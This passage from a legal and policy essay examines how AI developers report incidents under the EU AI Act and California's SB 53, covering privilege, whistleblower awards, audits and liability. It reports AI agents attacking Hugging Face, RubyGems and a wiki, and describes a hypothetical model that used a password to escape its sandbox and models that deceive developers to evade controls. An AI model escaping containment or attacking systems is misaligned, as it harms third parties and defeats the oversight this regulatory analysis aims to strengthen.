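This is close to Arlen's problem. OpenAI searched its old logs, found a breach that might otherwise have stayed secret, and then had to answer to a parliamentary inquiry and a government that was considering whether the company had broken the law. A developer that never searched would probably have avoided this. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching, but it began the review after the Hugging Face attack, so the episode doesn't show that a company would do so without public pressure.

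An outside authority could not easily repeat OpenAI's search. The week before the hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, Information Age reports. OpenAI's own models help with the review, so a regulator who wanted to check the result would have to find out what those models tend to miss.

### What counts as an incident

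As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

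OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September 2026 that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

#### The European definition

The wording of the Act makes a narrow reading possible. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, explain that its authors defined a "serious incident" for AI systems, which are products with a particular use, and never adapted the definition for the models inside them. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four things:

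- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face attack could plausibly count only as harm to property, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack.

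The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that add serious cybersecurity breaches, and the voluntary Code of Practice has similar wording. One example in the guidelines is a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch argue that a model can therefore be the attacker as well as the target. Their reading is sensible, since the duty exists to tell regulators about dangerous models, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

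Another difficulty is that the Act focuses on models placed on the EU market, while an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch think the Act covered the incident more clearly because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. If every agent had run on the internal model, OpenAI would have had a better argument for saying nothing.

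At the invented company, the model is due for release, so the engineer's finding is more likely to fall under the Act. But the problem harmed nobody, and it is unclear whether companies have to report such near misses. Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to require reporting when a near miss shows that a model poses a materially greater risk.

Even the number of reports OpenAI has filed is uncertain. After researchers revealed that its agents had taken over a German wiki, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from the company, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman may have meant a report about another incident, but the public can't check because the reports are confidential.

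#### California's definition

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, by the research organisation LawAI, argues that the law sets the threshold too high. LawAI points out that three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or enormous property damage. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody got hurt.

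The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer decides whether it does. LawAI thinks the Hugging Face attack probably didn't qualify under any of the four kinds.

It would replace these judgments with events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or attacking another computer system on its own. The engineer's finding would then be reportable, since her model used a password to leave its sandbox, and her manager would find it harder to argue that the incident was too minor. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control like the one at Hugging Face.

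### What an authority can do with a report

Under SB 53, a report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The manager's note, "sandbox misconfiguration found in testing; fixed", could almost serve as the description. LawAI notes that the Act does not let the state's emergency office, which receives the reports, demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

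Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But they choose which assessments to make, which gives them the incentive that worried Arlen: to assess less so that they have less to report.

LawAI's proposal would let the office compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the developer's systems with help from outside experts. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years. Investigators could then question engineers directly about what happened instead of relying on the company's account. But the state would have to hire people with the expertise to understand the engineers' answers, and they could probably earn far more at an AI company.

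The size of the penalty also matters. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same company could be fined $1.5 billion, which is enough for directors to take seriously if they think the Commission will impose it.

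The Commission gained its power to enforce these rules in August 2026, and by 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, ABC Color reports. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is now investigating the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Both companies had told the Commission about some of their incidents before the public learned of them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That is encouraging, but a regulator can learn little from such disclosures about the incidents a company chooses not to report.

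### Legal privilege

Even an authority with strong powers may not get the company's own analysis of what went wrong. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), American tax officials wanted the answers that managers had given to questions from Upjohn's lawyers about payments to foreign officials. The US Supreme Court let the company withhold them, holding that legal privilege can protect what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice.

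Privilege protects these conversations but not the facts discussed in them. The sandbox log existed before any lawyer saw it, so an authority that knew about it could still demand it. The lawyers' interview with the engineer, and their memo on how often such escapes had happened, would probably be privileged. Without them, the authority might have a log that it didn't know how to interpret, or one log among millions.

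Courts don't accept every claim of privilege. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even if nobody had threatened to sue. A developer that routinely investigates every sandbox escape would find it hard to argue that it did so only to get legal advice. A law that required such investigations would make the argument even harder.

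There is a good case for some secrecy. In the worked example, if the company could keep its monitoring results entirely to itself, the authorities' chance of discovering a harm would stay at 20%. Its expected liability would fall to 6% × 20% × $100 million, or $1.2 million, so it would save money by monitoring. The directors could then know more, but nobody outside could tell whether they had ignored what they knew.

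### Laws that depend on what someone knew

The main American law against hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to attack RubyGems. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case in incidents like this, but wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access.

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, explains why this problem will recur. Corporate liability usually starts with a person's act or state of mind, which the law attributes to the company. An AI system can cause harm without anyone having the knowledge or intent that the law requires. Petrin thinks real gaps in liability are rare, because the harm can usually be traced to a failure in design, testing or supervision. But a claimant still has to find evidence of that failure, and the company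 holds much of it.

Some American courts have partly solved this by adding together what different employees knew. The engineer knows that the model left its sandbox, and the release manager knows that the safety plan assumes it can't. Perhaps neither knows enough to see the danger, but the company arguably does.

A rule based on recklessness would make staff warnings valuable evidence, including emails like the ones two OpenAI employees sent about poor monitoring. But it could also lead a cautious lawyer to discourage such emails. A duty to report known incidents therefore needs to come with a duty to look for them. LawAI recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't protect itself by staying ignorant.

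### Paying employees to go outside

An employee can tell an authority where to look, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays some employees who do so. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a person whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects.

The same Act protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but the Supreme Court limited this protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, said it had fired him after he told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He hadn't told the SEC. The court held unanimously that he couldn't sue under Dodd-Frank, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

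Sarbanes-Oxley still protects an employee of a listed company who reports a suspected securities violation only to her manager. But she normally has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days before she can sue, and she can't recover double her lost pay, as she could under Dodd-Frank. A careful lawyer would therefore advise her to write to the SEC before, or at the same time as, she raises the problem at work, so the directors might learn about it from an investigator.

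The SEC's award rules partly counteract this. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having come to it on the day she reported internally. Using the internal system can also increase her award. The SEC has said that most of the employees who won awards had first raised their concerns inside the company. This suggests that awards don't eliminate internal reporting, though it doesn't show how many other employees skipped the internal channel.

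Awards may also give companies a reason to monitor. In the worked example, suppose awards raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 40% at a company that doesn't monitor, and left it at 60% at one that does. Expected liability would then be $4 million without monitoring and $3.6 million with it. Outside researchers like those who investigated RubyGems could have the same effect. But awards would do little about a test that a company never ran, because no employee would have the results to report.

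Awards would also be hard to adapt to AI safety. An award is a share of a penalty, so an engineer would get nothing for reporting a danger that broke no law. Even if the company had violated SB 53, a 30% share of the maximum penalty would be $300,000, which may not make up for losing a career at a frontier developer. A legislature could pay fixed sums from public funds for important safety information, but someone would have to decide what counted as important.

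The SEC's rules also don't fit a designated reporting officer very well. Compliance officers and internal auditors generally can't receive awards for what they learn at work, since finding problems is already their job. One exception applies if they have told the company and 120 days have passed. Another applies if they reasonably believe that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. With nine days until the release, the officer in the engineer's case would need the second exception, but the people in danger may not be investors.

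### Testing the remedies

#### Lower penalties for companies that report

Federal sentencing guidelines already offer a discount large enough to pass Arlen's test. A company that starts with the standard score faces a fine of one to two times a base amount. If it had an effective compliance programme and promptly reported the offence itself, the range can fall to 5–20% of that amount. If senior managers took part in the offence, the company can keep the credit for its programme only if it meets certain conditions, including that the people who run compliance report directly to the board.

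This is a good model for a federal AI law, because it rewards a company for giving its safety officer access to the directors without telling it how to arrange the rest of its management. But the discount matters only if the company would otherwise face a large penalty. If a sandbox escape broke no law, there is no penalty to discount, and a discount on a $1 million penalty isn't worth much to a frontier developer.

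In Europe, reporting a serious incident doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. Bastians and Herbosch suggest going further, with a safe harbour like aviation's that protects companies from sanctions for what they report. In a milder version, the AI Office would announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Either would help a general counsel persuade her colleagues to report, but the company would still risk bad publicity, which may worry a developer more than a fine, especially shortly before it sells shares.

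#### Signed statements

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but doesn't require anyone to certify that a report is accurate. In an explainer for technical staff, LawAI suggests that employees ask their company to have a member of technical staff validate each report before it goes to the state. The best person would be someone who worked on the assessment, because she would notice if the summary had changed the assessment's meaning.

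The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must already certify its financial reports, and a wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. A similar statement about safety would be most useful if it listed the tests the company had run and who had read the logs. An outside expert could then spot an omission, and a false entry would be easier to prove than a bad state of mind.

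#### Auditors who can talk to staff

An outside auditor can check whether managers have softened serious findings by tracing them from the logs to the directors' papers, but she needs a fairly large sample. If managers had softened one finding in twenty, tracing twenty findings would give her about a 64% chance of catching at least one softened finding, and tracing sixty would give her about a 95% chance. She should choose the findings herself, because a manager would leave out the ones he had softened.

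This method works only on findings that exist. To find out that nobody had run the sandbox test, the auditor would need to ask engineers what they hadn't had time to check, and they would have to trust her with the answer. She should be able to interview them without a manager or company lawyer present. At a developer where four people run such tests, she would also have to question all four, so that the company couldn't work out who had told her.

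#### Planted findings

An authority could also send invented reports through a company's channel, as Soltes did with corporate hotlines. For a more demanding test, it could put a fake record of a sandbox escape among the real logs to see whether anyone was checking them, which a hotline report can't show.

Governments already test airport security this way. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The airports had scanners, trained staff and written procedures, so an inspector who checked only for those would have judged security to be much better than it was.

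The authority would have to tell one or two directors about the test in advance, so that the company didn't cancel a release over a fake result. It also couldn't repeat the test very often, since engineers who expect planted findings may start to dismiss real ones. Even a company that passed ten tests out of ten could still be losing about a quarter of its findings. But if it failed one, the directors would know exactly where to look for the problem.

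### Making the company liable without a guilty manager

Petrin favours holding the company directly liable, based on whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care rather than on what particular managers knew. He expects managers' personal fault to matter much less as AI systems act more independently. Under this approach, if the engineer's model attacked someone's servers, the victim would have to show that the company had tested the model badly, but not who had made that decision.

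Macurdy, a New Jersey legislator, and Weil, a law professor who has helped design bills in New York and Rhode Island, go further in *If AI Developers Create the Risk, They Should Bear the Responsibility*. They would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, when its AI system did something that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified or deployed the system was at fault.

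The main advantage for internal reporting is that the company could no longer defend itself by hiding the memo. The directors would pay for the harm whether or not they had known about the danger, so they would want to hear about the danger in time to prevent the harm. Another LawAI paper, *AI Governance Under Political Constraints*, points out that lawmakers also wouldn't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because damages depend on the harm that actually happens.

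But Arlen's argument was about this kind of liability, in which the company pays even if its managers did nothing wrong. Whether it discourages monitoring depends on how easily others can discover the harm. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers, so OpenAI had little to gain by not looking. RubyGems saw an attack but didn't know who was behind it, and Services Australia apparently saw nothing. In cases like the last two, a developer that kept poor records could still escape liability, so the law would also need to reduce liability for developers that report themselves or penalize those that don't monitor.

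Liability also works badly for both catastrophes and near misses. A catastrophe could cost more than the company owns, and the company's decisions wouldn't take the excess into account. Nobody can sue over an escape that did no damage, so a near miss costs the company nothing. The engineer's finding is a near miss, so the directors would have a financial reason to care about it only if someone explained what the next escape might cost.
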